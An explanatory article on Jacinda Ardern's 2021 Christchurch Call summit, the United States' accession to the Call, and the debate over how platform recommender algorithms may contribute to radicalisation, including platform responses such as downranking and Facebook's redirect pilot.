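# Jacinda Ardern and the 2021 Christchurch Call summit: recommender algorithms and radicalisation

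## What was the 2021 Christchurch Call summit, and how did the United States come to join?

The Christchurch Call is a voluntary agreement between governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Jacinda Ardern, then Prime Minister of New Zealand, and President Emmanuel Macron of France launched it in Paris on 15 May 2019, two months after a terrorist livestreamed an attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. In May 2021 they chaired a virtual summit for the second anniversary. The United States, which had declined to join in 2019, took part as a supporter for the first time. Members agreed to study recommender algorithms, which choose and order what a platform shows each user, and the part they may play in leading people towards extremism.

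### The attack and the agreement

The attacker, an Australian white nationalist, killed 51 people at two mosques on 15 March 2019 and shot and wounded another 40. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* (Bromell, 2021) describes what happened online. Shortly before the shooting, the attacker uploaded a manifesto to seven file-sharing sites and asked users on the message board 8chan to spread it. He then livestreamed the first 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook from a body camera. The video had been online for nearly an hour when the New Zealand police flagged it, and it drew about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

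The video spread mostly through copies. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million of them, blocking 1.2 million at upload and taking down the other 300,000 after they had been posted. More than a month later, re-edited versions with altered digital identifiers were still appearing on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

Facebook's detection software failed to recognise what the footage showed; the company's policy director for counter-terrorism reportedly told members of the US Congress that there was "not enough gore". Recommender algorithms, which are separate from detection software, pick what users see next. Bromell says only that they "may have" suggested the livestream to people as trending content. The algorithm work that members agreed on in 2021 concerned recommendation, and mostly how a person's online reading and viewing might lead to extremist material over time, rather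 than how a single video spreads.

The Christchurch Call sets out separate commitments for governments and online service providers, and a third set for both together. Governments commit to enforcing existing laws against terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), and to addressing the causes of extremism through education, media literacy and "the fight against inequality". Companies commit to preventing uploads of TVEC, removing what gets through, reporting publicly on removals, reducing the specific risk from livestreaming, and reviewing algorithms that may drive users towards TVEC. Civil society organisations take part without making pledges. They advise governments and companies, press for transparency and help users who appeal against a removal. An Advisory Network of these organisations and academics formed for this purpose.

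Bromell stresses that the commitments are non-binding and argues that the headline aim of eliminating TVEC is out of reach, because achieving it completely would take censorship severe enough to wreck the "free, open and secure internet" that the signatories also promise to protect. The members also have no single agreed definition of TVEC, which bears on the American objection.

Much of the practical work ran through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in July 2017. In September 2019, in response to the attack and the Call, GIFCT agreed to restructure as an independent body. *Christchurch Call*, a background page from New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, also lists three linked crisis protocols for alerting governments and companies after an attack. By the time of the summit, members had used these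 twice, after attacks in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona, as the journalist Derek Cheng reported in *Christchurch Call marks two years, hones in on 'online journeys' to radicalisation* (2021).

### How a recommender algorithm works

A large platform holds far more material than anyone could look through, so software has to choose. Designs differ between companies, but the basic cycle runs like this:

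1. The platform records what each user does: what they click, how long they watch, what they share, whom they follow, what they scroll past.
2. A statistical model uses those records, together with the records of users who behaved similarly, to estimate how the user will respond to each item it could show next.
3. The software turns the estimates into a score for each item and sorts the items, with the highest score at the top of the feed or first in the queue.
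4. The user responds, or doesn't. The response goes into the records, and the next round of estimates shifts accordingly.

The ranking depends heavily on what goes into the score. Suppose the model gives a user a 20 per cent chance of clicking on a cooking clip and expects one minute of viewing after the click. For a long political monologue, it gives a 10 per cent chance and expects eight minutes. A platform that ranks by clicks puts the cooking clip first, while one that ranks by expected viewing time puts the monologue first, since 10 per cent of eight minutes is 0.8 minutes and 20 per cent of one minute is only 0.2. Neither calculation includes whether the monologue is true, decent or an incitement to violence. Those factors affect the ranking only if engineers decide to add a term for them or to make the software push certain items down.

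This cycle could favour extreme material because anger and alarm hold attention, and a score built on attention rewards whatever produces them. The Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch Call not yet realised* describes the worry as a loop in which people look at distorted material, the system responds to their attention by showing them more, and their picture of the world becomes steadily more distorted. Recommendations could also drift towards extreme material for statistical reasons, without any special appeal to anger. A small group of devoted viewers who watch one extremist channel after another leaves a clear pattern in the data. A newcomer who watches one of those videos out of curiosity now resembles the group a little, and the model may then offer the next video the group watched, which increases the resemblance if the newcomer watches it.

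Researchers call the resulting extra exposure algorithmic amplification. The same mechanism could also reduce exposure, because most users do not want extremist videos and a model that predicts their behaviour accurately will learn not to recommend any. People who do want such material can find it without recommendations, by searching or following links from friends. The mechanism alone therefore does not determine how much amplification happens on a real platform, or which users it affects.

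In discussing the summit's agenda, Just Security's *On Christchurch Call Anniversary, a Step Closer to Eradicating Terrorism Online?* (2021) argues that personal data matter as much as code, because an algorithm gets its power from the records it works on. A study of algorithms alone, it says, can miss the role of data collection and microtargeting. The article adds that the companies' business models were "not on the table".

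### Why the United States stayed out in 2019

The United States did not sign the Call in Paris, although most of its close allies and the main American platforms (Amazon, Facebook, Google, Twitter and YouTube) did. President Donald Trump did not attend. The day before the launch, according to the Daily Herald, White House officials raised concerns that the document might conflict with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. In a statement that Euronews (2019) carried, the White House condemned TVEC "in the strongest terms" and said it was "not currently in a position to join the endorsement".

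As an alternative, the White House wanted governments to promote credible counter-narratives first, arguing in a statement quoted by HuffPost that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech is productive speech." In reporting the refusal, HuffPost mentioned Trump's repeated complaint, which it called false, that social media companies were silencing conservatives. That complaint may have given the administration a reason largely unrelated to constitutional law to avoid a pledge to remove more content, though the White House did not say so.

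*The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019), from DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's unit for research on online extremism and disinformation, argued that a close reading of the Call did not support the constitutional objection. The drafters had avoided any government-mandated speech code and had tied all action to human rights and fundamental freedoms. The text favours DFRLab's reading, because governments promise to enforce "applicable laws", which in the United States must already satisfy the First Amendment, and only to "consider" further measures.

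The First Amendment restrains the government but not private companies, which may delete lawful posts under their own rules. A government that joins companies in a pledge to eliminate a loosely defined category of content might still press them to remove speech that it could not ban itself. No wording in a voluntary agreement can rule this out, because it depends on how officials behave afterwards. A Just Security article by a member of the Call's Advisory Network reported the network's similar concern that other member governments with little tolerance for dissent could misuse the tools built against TVEC. The article pointed to India, a founding supporter that had shut down the internet in Kashmir and censored social media during farmers' protests.

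Most specialists in extremism seem to have found the American refusal puzzling. Amarnath Amarasingam, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada, told Hendrix (2021, *US joins Christchurch Call to Action*) that signing was "kind of a no-brainer" because the Call did little more than encourage good practice across the industry.

### The accession of 7 May 2021

The United States changed its position after Joe Biden became president. In March 2021, on the second anniversary of the attack, his State Department said that the United States supported the intent of the Call, and it encouraged companies to enforce their own terms of service. On 7 May, a week before the summit, the administration announced that it would join. The State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, gave a domestic reason as well as the diplomatic one. HSToday quotes him as describing countering violent extremism at home, including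 racially or ethnically motivated extremism, as "a compelling priority".

The United States joined with reservations. In the *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021), the White House applauded the Call's language on human rights and the rule of law, but said that as a member it would do nothing that breached the First Amendment's protection of free speech and association or people's "reasonable expectations of privacy". The State Department, quoted by Hendrix, added that it would continue working with governments and companies "on a voluntary basis".

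The decision to join was a smaller reversal of the 2019 refusal than it looked. The Trump and Biden administrations both endorsed the Call's goal but put the First Amendment above the agreement. Trump's officials gave this as a reason to stay out, while Biden's joined on the condition that the First Amendment took precedence, which was fairly easy because the Call was not binding. The privacy reservation was new. It is directly relevant to the work on algorithms, because finding out where a recommender algorithm leads people requires looking at records of what they saw and clicked.

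*France and New Zealand convene summit on online terrorist content* (2021), published by the French Embassy in the UK, reproduces a joint press release in which Ardern and Macron welcomed the United States' decision to join. Ardern argued in it that, with the big American companies already taking part, having their government "on board" would strengthen the effort. The practical change is harder to identify. Ardern told AP (2021) that the United States had been contributing consistently before it formally joined, and joining did not change American law, including the rules that give platforms legal immunity for what their users post. Asked about those rules after the summit, Ardern answered that each country makes its own laws.

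### The summit of 14–15 May

The leaders met by video on 14 May in Europe and America, when it was already the morning of 15 May in New Zealand. They had not met since September 2019 because of COVID-19. Ardern chaired from Wellington and Macron from the Fort de Brégançon, the French presidential retreat on the Mediterranean coast. Justin Trudeau, the Canadian Prime Minister, attended, and Boris Johnson of Britain sent a recorded video. Biden did not take part; Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, represented the United States. Facebook sent Nick Clegg, its vice-president for global affairs, in place of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. International journalists questioned Ardern by live stream, and the event's moderator, Stacey Kirk, sat with her in Wellington.

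Published attendance figures differ. MFAT's *Case Study* reports that 34 governments, eight companies and 30 civil society organisations were represented, while Cheng reported 14 state leaders and 120 Call members. There were fewer leaders than governments because many governments sent someone else. The United States sent Blinken, and Australia sent its home affairs minister, Karen Andrews, as SBS's *New Zealand and France lead global push to de-radicalise the internet* (2021) reported.

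The figure of 120 is harder to explain. MFAT's three numbers add up to 72 delegations, so 120 must count something other than delegations. It may be the number of individual people, or the size of the whole membership. The membership included 55 governments, the European Commission, two international organisations and ten companies, or 68 in all, and an Advisory Network of about 50 would bring the total to 120. Either way, MFAT's count is the better guide to who was represented, and it implies that some 20 supporting governments were absent.

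Much of the negotiating was over before the leaders appeared. Ellen Strickland of InternetNZ, the body that manages New Zealand's internet domain, described the day as the culmination of "a few weeks of intense collaboration" on work plans, in RNZ's *Christchurch Call second anniversary summit gets underway* (2021). The leaders endorsed a plan with four areas of work: a larger and more diverse Call community, stronger crisis response, better transparency and reporting, and an understanding of how algorithms, at-risk users and extremist networks interact on the way to radicalisation. A civil society figure, Sasha Havlicek, who headed the think tank ISD, co-chaired the working group on algorithms and positive interventions, according to ISD's *Christchurch Call two year anniversary summit* (2021). (A positive intervention steers a user at risk towards help or other content.)

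The speeches showed that the agreement allowed for very different views of the problem. Johnson focused on removal, saying that British authorities had taken down more than 300,000 pieces of terrorist material in a decade. Facebook had taken down about as many copies of the Christchurch video in a single day. Macron told AP that new European regulations would help, whereas Washington had stressed a week earlier that its cooperation would be voluntary. Members of the Advisory Network warned that treating violent extremism only as an online problem would not solve it.

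In two sentences quoted by Just Security, Blinken called violent extremism, particularly the racially or ethnically motivated kind, one of America's highest counterterrorism priorities, and urged members to do everything they can to stop extremists "from recruiting and radicalizing people online". He did not mention algorithms in either sentence, Psaki did not mention them in her statement of 7 May, and AP, RNZ and Cheng report no remark by Blinken on the subject. The United States came to the summit as a supporter of the Call in general, and the public pressure on algorithms came from Ardern.

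## Why did Ardern make algorithms a priority, and what did she ask for?

Ardern had been pressing the platforms about their part in radicalisation since the days after the attack. In March 2019 she said that they were "the publisher. Not just the postman", and that there could not be "a case of all profit no responsibility", remarks the NZ Herald quoted two years later. Unlike a postman, who is responsible only for delivery, a publisher chooses what to print and can be sued over it. The comparison has some force because recommender algorithms also choose what users see, even though no editor has read the material first.

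Two months later, in the Christchurch Call, companies promised to review algorithms that "may drive users towards and/or amplify" TVEC, to look for points where they could intervene, and "to implement changes where this occurs". They might, for example, use the same algorithms to send people towards counter-narratives. Governments and companies also jointly pledged to share information about the effects of algorithms and to develop ways of redirecting users.

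Outsiders would have struggled to check whether the companies kept this promise. The companies were to review themselves, and the drafters made reporting optional. They wrote that the work "may include" reporting mechanisms, provided that these did not compromise trade secrets or weaken the companies' practices through "unnecessary disclosure". A company can call almost any detail of its ranking a trade secret, so this condition left companies free to withhold a great deal.

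A year and a half after the launch, the New Zealand and French governments' *Christchurch Call community consultation* asked supporters what they had done, how effective they thought the Call was and where it needed more work. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, singled out the crisis protocols and the reform of GIFCT as especially noteworthy results. Both mainly improved the response to an attack and the video of it. Much less had been done about what people see in the months or years before an attack. The NZ Herald called algorithms the main area of limited progress, and said progress there depended on companies researching their own platforms and sharing their findings. Ardern described the consultation report as the foundation for the work plan that leaders would agree in May 2021.

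### The Royal Commission's evidence

Between the two summits, Ardern also gained a more specific argument. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Terrorist Attack on Christchurch Masjidain (the two mosques), which had interviewed the attacker, published its report in December 2020. The report recorded his claim that he seldom commented on far-right forums and had found YouTube "a far more significant source of information and inspiration", a sentence quoted by Lawfare and many other outlets. According to Cohen in the Daily Dot, Ardern said this statement "particularly stood out" and planned to raise it with YouTube.

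The Commission's own conclusions were more guarded. It found that the attacker spent much time on far-right material on YouTube and that this exposure "may have contributed to his actions", adding that it was "plausible to conclude that it did". In its answers to questions from the community, it thought it likely that far-right online communities and other material he found on the internet had affected his thinking. It did not mention recommendations in either passage. The Commission also had "no doubt" that he had done considerably more online than it could reconstruct.

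How he came to the videos matters. Vice's *Christchurch shooter who killed 51 was radicalized on YouTube and Facebook* quotes another passage, in which the Commission said that he "subscribed to right-wing channels on YouTube". Subscribing is a deliberate choice, but YouTube's software might first have introduced him to those channels, or he might have found them by searching or through links on a message board. Only a record of how he reached each video could show which happened.

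The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Terrorist Attack on Christchurch Masjidain could not have settled the matter by investigating YouTube, because its terms of reference, set by Ardern's own government, excluded the activity of organisations outside the public sector, "such as media platforms". The terms, reproduced in the Commission's *Establishment of the Royal Commission and our Terms of Reference*, did include the attacker's use of social media, so it could examine what he watched but not how YouTube chose what to show him. *Anti-social media*, a 2019 paper by Mason and Errington for the Helen Clark Foundation, a New Zealand think tank, had already warned that the exclusion left the question of the platforms "outstanding".

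Press reports stated the attacker's claim more firmly. An Australian Associated Press report in The Leader listed as a key finding of the Commission that he "was radicalised on YouTube and other online spaces", and then described how YouTube's algorithms link users to similar videos. A reader would naturally conclude that the Commission had connected his radicalisation to the algorithms.

The attacker was also a poor witness. On the day of the attack he told police that there were "nine more shooters", which he later admitted was untrue, and the Commission described parts of his manifesto as trolling. Later research has cast doubt on what he said about his online life. RNZ's *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out* reported that he had posted anonymously on the message board 4chan for four years, and had written there in March and August 2018 that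 he planned an attack. In their book *He Told Us* (June 2026), the researchers Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski criticise the Commission for accepting his account of YouTube and the forums, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2026). 1News' *Chch mosque attack inquiry asked the wrong question, researchers say* (2026) reported that they also dispute the finding that he acted alone, pointing to his use of the messaging app Discord. In *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?* (2026), Damien Rogers, an academic at Massey University, saw an "embarrassingly large gulf" between what the two found with few resources and what the Commission disclosed.

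If the attacker was a regular on 4chan, personalised recommendations probably played a smaller part in his radicalisation than Ardern had reason to think in 2021. 4chan shows everyone the same board and moves threads up when people reply to them, instead of building a feed around each user's past behaviour. He could still have watched a great deal on YouTube, and its software could have chosen some of it. Ardern could not have known about the later research, but even in 2021 his testimony justified investigating recommender algorithms and fell well short of showing that one had radicalised him.

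### What she said in May 2021

Ardern's public statements that month mostly stayed within those limits. In the joint release of 8 May, published by the French Embassy in the UK, she said she wanted the Call's members to "grow our shared understanding of algorithmic processes" that could cause harm, radicalise people or incite terrorism, and to develop "positive interventions".

Ardern explained the choice on RNZ's Morning Report on 14 May. She said governments and companies now had a quick response ready for another attack like Christchurch, and she wanted to move beyond crisis response. Citing the Royal Commission, she said the terrorist had described how he reached content that led to "what you could assume could be further radicalisation". Her cautious wording fairly reflected what the Commission knew. RNZ's *Plan for Christchurch Call to target social media algorithms welcomed* (2021)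 also quoted Paul Brislen, a technology commentator, who thought the companies would "do anything" to avoid adjusting "the way they use maths to make money". Brislen welcomed her plan for that reason, but doubted that governments could manage it in isolation.

At the summit the next morning, she told the other leaders that the work plan's item on algorithms was meant to "find ways to intervene positively" on the path to radicalisation, Just Security reported. At the press conference afterwards, she said in a remark most outlets quoted that "the existence of algorithms themselves is not necessarily the problem"; what mattered was whether companies used them ethically. According to Cheng, she wanted companies to be more open about where their algorithms eventually lead people. She also asked, "What are we doing to have resilient users?", and wanted a new generation to have the skills to deal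 with radical material and disinformation.

The Leader reported that Ardern called algorithms "probably the biggest focus" for the Call over the coming year and credited many platforms with "significant change" since the attack. She said the companies had expressed a real desire at the forum to use algorithms for positive interventions. The Fiji Times noted that she did not elaborate on how the companies would change the algorithms that drive harmful content.

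Some of the claims in these statements are much easier for a company to accept than others. Almost everyone accepts that algorithms are not bad in themselves, since a platform with millions of videos has to sort them somehow. Positive interventions are also fairly easy to accept, because a platform can add them without changing its recommendations. For example, it can put a link to a support group above the results when someone searches for neo-Nazi material. Building resilience leaves part of the work to schools and families. It may well help people cope with what the software recommends, but it doesn't change the software.

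Transparency requires more of a company. Ardern wanted to know where users end up, which a company could in principle disclose without publishing its code. But it would have to measure this first, and the results might embarrass the company.

"Ethical use" is the hardest to interpret, and Ardern did not define it. Writing in The Conversation, Collins compared algorithms to waiters who bring diners whatever will keep them eating, because the restaurant's owner profits from every plate. Ethical waiters would sometimes bring a salad, even if the diner then left. Collins therefore defined an ethical algorithm as one designed with the intention of promoting less harmful content, even if people then watch less. Collins preferred making harmful material harder to find to banning it, and admitted that someone would still have to decide what counts as healthy.

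That would be a real change to ranking, and the company would have less attention to sell to advertisers. Ardern did not ask for anything that far-reaching at the summit, although it is an attractive reading of her phrase.

### The commitment in the work plan

The work plan was more cautious than the phrase "ethical algorithms" suggests. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, quotes the plan. Members would set up a "multi-stakeholder process" for working out which methods were safe to use and which information stakeholders would need, "without compromising trade secrets", to "better understand the outcomes of algorithmic processes and their potential to amplify TVEC" (terrorist and violent extremist content). Results were due between November 2021 and May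 2022. Related work would explore the user journey towards TVEC and its role in radicalisation.

Taken literally, this commitment is a promise to design a process for identifying methods and information that others could use to study what algorithms do. Their findings might then suggest where to intervene. No company promised in this commitment to change how it ranks content. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call Second Anniversary* describes the aim as "building understanding". In the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Christchurch Call further bolsters online safety*, Karen Andrews, Australia's home affairs minister, said that participants had agreed to "further research the link" between algorithms and radicalisation.

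The new commitment was weaker on changing the algorithms than the 2019 promise "to implement changes", which still stood but had no date in the plan for the coming year. It was somewhat stronger on access. The companies had undertaken in 2019 to review their own systems, and in 2021 they agreed that outsiders should be able to understand the results, and to a timetable for working out how. I think this was the main concession Ardern obtained on algorithms, though it came with the trade-secrets proviso.

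It made sense to start by trying to understand the algorithms' effects. Knott and colleagues, who reviewed the research later that year, concluded that governments considering regulation "don't yet know enough" about what recommender algorithms do to users. A government that ordered companies to change how they ranked content in 2021 would have struggled to specify the change or tell whether it had worked.

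### Terms of service and Section 230

Reporters at the press conference raised Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American law that bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In Ardern's comparison between a postman and a publisher, the law made platforms much more like the postman. She declined to press for reform and said, "we ask tech companies to do no more than uphold their terms of service".

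As a position on algorithms, this has an obvious gap. Terms of service set out what users may post, but they don't usually cover what the company recommends, and the company writes them itself. They also allow borderline content, which comes close to breaking the rules. A platform could therefore enforce all of its terms and still recommend hours of such material to someone who had shown a passing interest in it. Ardern was answering a question about legal immunity, and in the same press conference she asked for more transparency than any terms of service required. Even so, "no more than" is hard to reconcile with her own demand for ethical algorithms, or with the responsibility she had wanted platforms to accept in 2019.

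Her critics blamed the way the companies make money. Mason and Errington had argued in 2019 that borderline material attracts more likes, shares and comments, which give a company more data for targeting advertisements, and that Facebook therefore had "a clear conflict of interest" in policing it. They wanted an independent regulator and a statutory duty of care requiring companies to take reasonable measures against harm or face penalties. In its editorial on the summit, the Otago Daily Times doubted that improvement would come quickly, "or even at all, without regulation". *Challenges in regulating online content*, a New Zealand working paper, also argued that the platforms had too much influence to go unregulated, but conceded that harmful communication is exceptionally difficult to regulate.

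Understanding the problem does not by itself change a company's incentives, either. Scoop's *On How The Christchurch Call Serves Big Tech* argued in October 2022 that companies can also use what they learn about how people get drawn deeper into extremist content to draw people deeper into content that carries advertisements.

American legislators were already discussing a proposal that, according to the NZ Herald, would have removed immunity from platforms that used algorithms to increase engagement unless the user had specifically agreed. The US Supreme Court later took up whether Section 230, the source of that immunity, protected recommendations as well as the posts themselves. The case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, concerned YouTube's alleged role in radicalising the men behind the Paris attacks of November 2015. The Court disposed of it in 2023 without answering the question.

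Ardern had good reasons not to campaign for changes to American law. The United States had joined the Call a week earlier, on the condition that the First Amendment took precedence, and such a campaign by a foreign prime minister might have driven it away without winning a vote in Congress. She also needed the companies' cooperation, because they held the data that any study would need and New Zealand could not compel them to hand it over on a scale that mattered. Even the European Union, with far more leverage, made slow progress on this. In September 2023 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023) advised New Zealand ministers that Europe's Digital Services Act gave researchers a legal route to platform data, but that the authorities had yet to work out how to reconcile it with privacy rules.

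She was not against legislation in general, either. In 2021 her government had a bill before Parliament that, the NZ Herald explained, could have exposed Facebook to a takedown notice for the Christchurch video and a $200,000 fine if it failed to act in time. That fine is tiny for a company with tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue, and the power the Herald described applied to removing content rather than to how algorithms recommend it.

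The voluntary approach looks right for getting a study started but weak for changing anything. If the companies supplied the information, members would learn something they could not easily learn otherwise. But the plan had no next step if the companies stalled or the findings pointed to a change that would cost them money. Ardern could have left Section 230 alone and still asked the companies to say in advance what they would do if the study found harm.

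### Her later statements

In May 2022, a year after the summit, Ardern asked companies for more in a speech at Harvard University. She again told them to uphold their terms of service, but she also said that algorithms make choices for users that can at worst radicalise them, and that companies urgently needed to develop and deploy algorithms responsibly. This was closer to a demand about design than anything she had said in May 2021. RNZ's *Slaves to the algorithm?* (2022), published the same week, said the algorithms "still operate unchecked".

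There was frustration inside the Call too. At the leaders' summit in September 2022, several speakers pointed to a "lack of traction" on the algorithm commitments and to outsiders' inability to audit the systems, according to InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call*. Ardern still responded with research, but now it had funding. The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes was a project of about $1.5 million, as reported in The Spinoff's *The big three missing from Christchurch Call announcement*. The Call's focus was also widening. In a joint statement that year, Ardern and Macron described work on disinformation, harassment, abuse and hatred as critical to the Call's future, according to the letter *Future-Proofing the Christchurch Call* (2023). These topics included a good deal of lawful speech, the area in which the United States had been most wary.

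Ardern left office in January 2023 and stayed on as New Zealand's special envoy for the Call. That June, in the Washington Post, she presented the Call as a model for governing artificial intelligence, with governments, companies and civil society working together, and argued that the technology was moving too fast for any single regulation to fix. Her successors in government also linked the Call to AI. In the Cabinet paper of September 2023, they expected the algorithm project and "related work on AI safety" to play a growing part in the Call. In May 2024 Macron and Christopher Luxon, by then New Zealand's Prime Minister, handed coordination of the Call to a new non-governmental foundation (*Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, Scoop).

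## How did the platforms respond?

The companies mostly answered Ardern by pointing to things they were already doing, and none of their reported remarks promised a new change to ranking. Google responded through YouTube, which it owns. YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, came closest to the subject of recommendations, writing in a tweet quoted by The Leader that YouTube was continuing "to strengthen our policies, improve transparency, and restrict borderline content". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted the internet to be a "force for good", according to *Christchurch Pact Will Use Algorithms to ‘Restrict Borderline Content’* (2021), an article on the conservative American site NewsBusters. Cheng's report of the summit has no remark from Facebook's representative, Nick Clegg, and mentions Amazon only as a member.

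Twitter does not seem to have issued a statement about the summit. Two and a half weeks earlier, its head of US public policy had explained its position on algorithms to a Senate subcommittee. In *Testimony of Lauren Culbertson*, Culbertson (2021) said that users had been able to switch between a ranked timeline and a chronological one since 2018. She also described a new programme to study how Twitter's algorithms affected people. When it announced the programme, Twitter acknowledged that a system built to help "could start to behave differently than was intended". It planned to share its findings publicly, which was closer to the transparency Ardern wanted than anything in Wojcicki's tweet. But Culbertson mentioned neither extremism nor the Call.

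### The industry's joint statement

In 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, Google and Amazon responded to the Call with a joint nine-point plan (Facebook, 2019). The nearest equivalent in 2021 was *Progress Continues for the Christchurch Call to Action* (2021) from GIFCT, the industry's counter-terrorism body, which by then had 17 member companies.

Most of the statement concerns what happens after an attack. Under GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol, members alert one another when footage of the violence appears on a member's platform. They also share hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file, so that other companies' software can recognise copies. GIFCT had stopped requiring a video to be going viral before the protocol applied, because it wanted members to act at the first sign of such a video.

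GIFCT also reported responding to more than 140 incidents since 2019. That figure covers any attack after which members shared information, though Just Security took it as the number of times the protocol had been applied. GIFCT had declared the full protocol only for the Halle and Glendale attacks, and was slow both times. According to Cheng, it declared the protocol for Halle five hours after the first communication about the attack. The Glendale shooting began just after 2.30pm, and GIFCT declared the protocol at 9pm. Members then shared just under 1,200 hashes, covering 198 visually different videos.

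GIFCT mentioned algorithms in one sentence near the end, in a list of the work plan's topics, which it said it looked forward to supporting. The emphasis on hashes is understandable, since companies can share them without revealing how they rank content. But a hash only matches a file already identified as terrorist material, so it can't stop a recommender algorithm from showing the same person a white nationalist commentator's lawful videos every evening for months. GIFCT's technical working group did spend two years on algorithms, first on which types caused most concern and then on how to study them. For the third year, GIFCT (2022) offered to fund research on machine translation.

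### Downranking borderline content

Platforms restrict borderline content mainly by recommending it less. Knott and colleagues reviewed the companies' disclosures and think that people probably judge which items come close to breaking the rules, and that the companies then use those judgements to train software to spot similar items. The platform lowers the scores of the items the software finds. Outsiders don't know whether it does this inside the recommender algorithm or in a separate step afterwards.

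Downranking a video changes its position only if the reduction is large enough. In the earlier example, the political monologue scored 0.8 and the cooking clip 0.2. If the platform halves the monologue's score, it falls to 0.4 and the monologue still ranks first. If the platform cuts the score by 80 per cent, it falls to 0.16 and the cooking clip ranks first. In either case, the platform could truthfully report that it downranked borderline content.

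In 2019 YouTube reported that a series of changes to its recommendations had cut the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation by 70 per cent. Knott and colleagues point out that this figure also includes the effect of removing videos. They cite a 2020 study by Faddoul and colleagues that checked the claim for conspiracy videos. It roughly confirmed the 70 per cent drop but found a later rebound, which left a net reduction of only 40 per cent. On those figures, exposure doubled from 30 per cent of its original level at the low point to 60 per cent in 2020. The net reduction is still an improvement, and the study is probably the best outside evidence that downranking had an effect, although it doesn't cover extremist videos specifically.

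In September 2021, four months after the summit, Facebook listed the types of content it demotes, but it disclosed less about the results. The list separates posts that human reviewers have judged borderline from posts that software has flagged as likely to break the rules but no reviewer has confirmed as violations. Facebook could also change its ranking quickly. After the 2020 US election, it gave more weight to a score for the quality of a news outlet's journalism, and it apparently reversed the change before the end of the year.

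The figures companies often quoted were poor measures of success. Facebook reported a "proactive detection rate" of over 90 per cent, meaning that of the rule-breaking material it acted on, its software had found over 90 per cent before users reported it. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked internal documents in 2021, cited company studies suggesting that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech. Both figures can be right. If users post 1,000 hateful items and Facebook acts on 40, 38 of which its software found first, the detection rate is 95 per cent even though 96 per cent of the hateful items stay up.

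YouTube's "violating view rate", which it put below 0.2 per cent of views, was a better measure because it came from a sample of everything people watched. However, YouTube's own staff classified the sample, and borderline videos don't count as violations. To check downranking, an outsider would need at least a sample of what the company treats as borderline and a record of how often people saw it with and without the penalty, but the companies published neither.

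### Facebook's redirect pilot

The existing measure that best fitted Ardern's idea of a positive intervention was Facebook's redirect programme. When users in the United States or Australia searched Facebook for any of 191 terms, such as "heil hitler" or the name of the neo-Nazi group Atomwaffen, they saw a warning that the term might be associated with dangerous groups. A link led to an organisation that helps people leave extremism, either Life After Hate or Exit Australia. Gizmodo Australia took these details from an evaluation by Moonshot, a company that works against online extremism. The results run from November 2019 to March 2020:

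| Step | Number | Share of previous step | Share of all searches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant searches | 57,523 | | 100% |
| Clicks on the link | 2,288 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Conversations begun | 25 | 1.1% | 0.04% |

That is one conversation for every 2,300 searches. The NZ Herald describes the first figure as searches and Gizmodo Australia describes it as prompts shown, but the two are equal if each search produced one prompt. Neither is a count of people, so someone who searched ten times may appear ten times, and the share of people who clicked could be higher than 4 per cent. Many of those searching may also have been researchers, journalists or curious people who did not need help.

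The pilot showed that Facebook could put the link in front of people who searched for neo-Nazi terms, and that a few of them started talking to someone. It is unknown whether this prevented any violence or changed anyone's mind, because the published figures don't include what happened after the conversations began, or what similar users did without a prompt. The NZ Herald argued that the programme was worth having if any of the 25 might have become another Christchurch attacker. That is a fair argument for running such a cheap programme, but it assumes that the programme can prevent violence, which an evaluation would have to demonstrate.

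Facebook could have tested this better by showing the prompt after a random half of the relevant searches and comparing what users did next. Attacks are too rare to compare, so it would have had to measure something more common, such as whether users joined extremist groups or searched for the same terms again.

According to Moonshot's *Facebook Redirect Programme*, the pilot was meant to test the design and inform later versions, so it did not set out to measure prevention. Moonshot called the pilot "broadly successful", but Facebook had hired it to do the evaluation, and Moonshot later worked with Facebook on expanding the programme to Indonesia and Germany. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, cited the same 25 conversations when it extended the programme to Pakistan and the UK, Social Media Today reported.

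The programme's bigger limitation, for the question Ardern had raised, is that it responds to searches. A person who types "heil hitler" has already found the subject, while someone whose feed gradually fills with milder material may never type any of the 191 terms. The prompt also does not change what the recommender algorithm shows either person.

In July 2021 Facebook tried pop-ups that asked some users whether they had seen extremist content or were worried about someone they knew. The Counter Extremism Project objected in *Facebook’s “Redirect Initiative” Puts Onus On Users To Identify Extremism* (2021) that this left users to identify extremism themselves.

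### Do users share the responsibility?

Facebook had already defended the idea that users share responsibility for what they see. In *You and the Algorithm: It Takes Two to Tango*, published in March, Clegg (2021) rejected the picture of people as "powerless victims" of manipulative software. In the text republished by SmartCompany, he compared the feed to a dinner that a couple make together, where one chooses the ingredients at the supermarket and the other decides what to cook. Similarly, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and Facebook's ranking arranges what those sources post.

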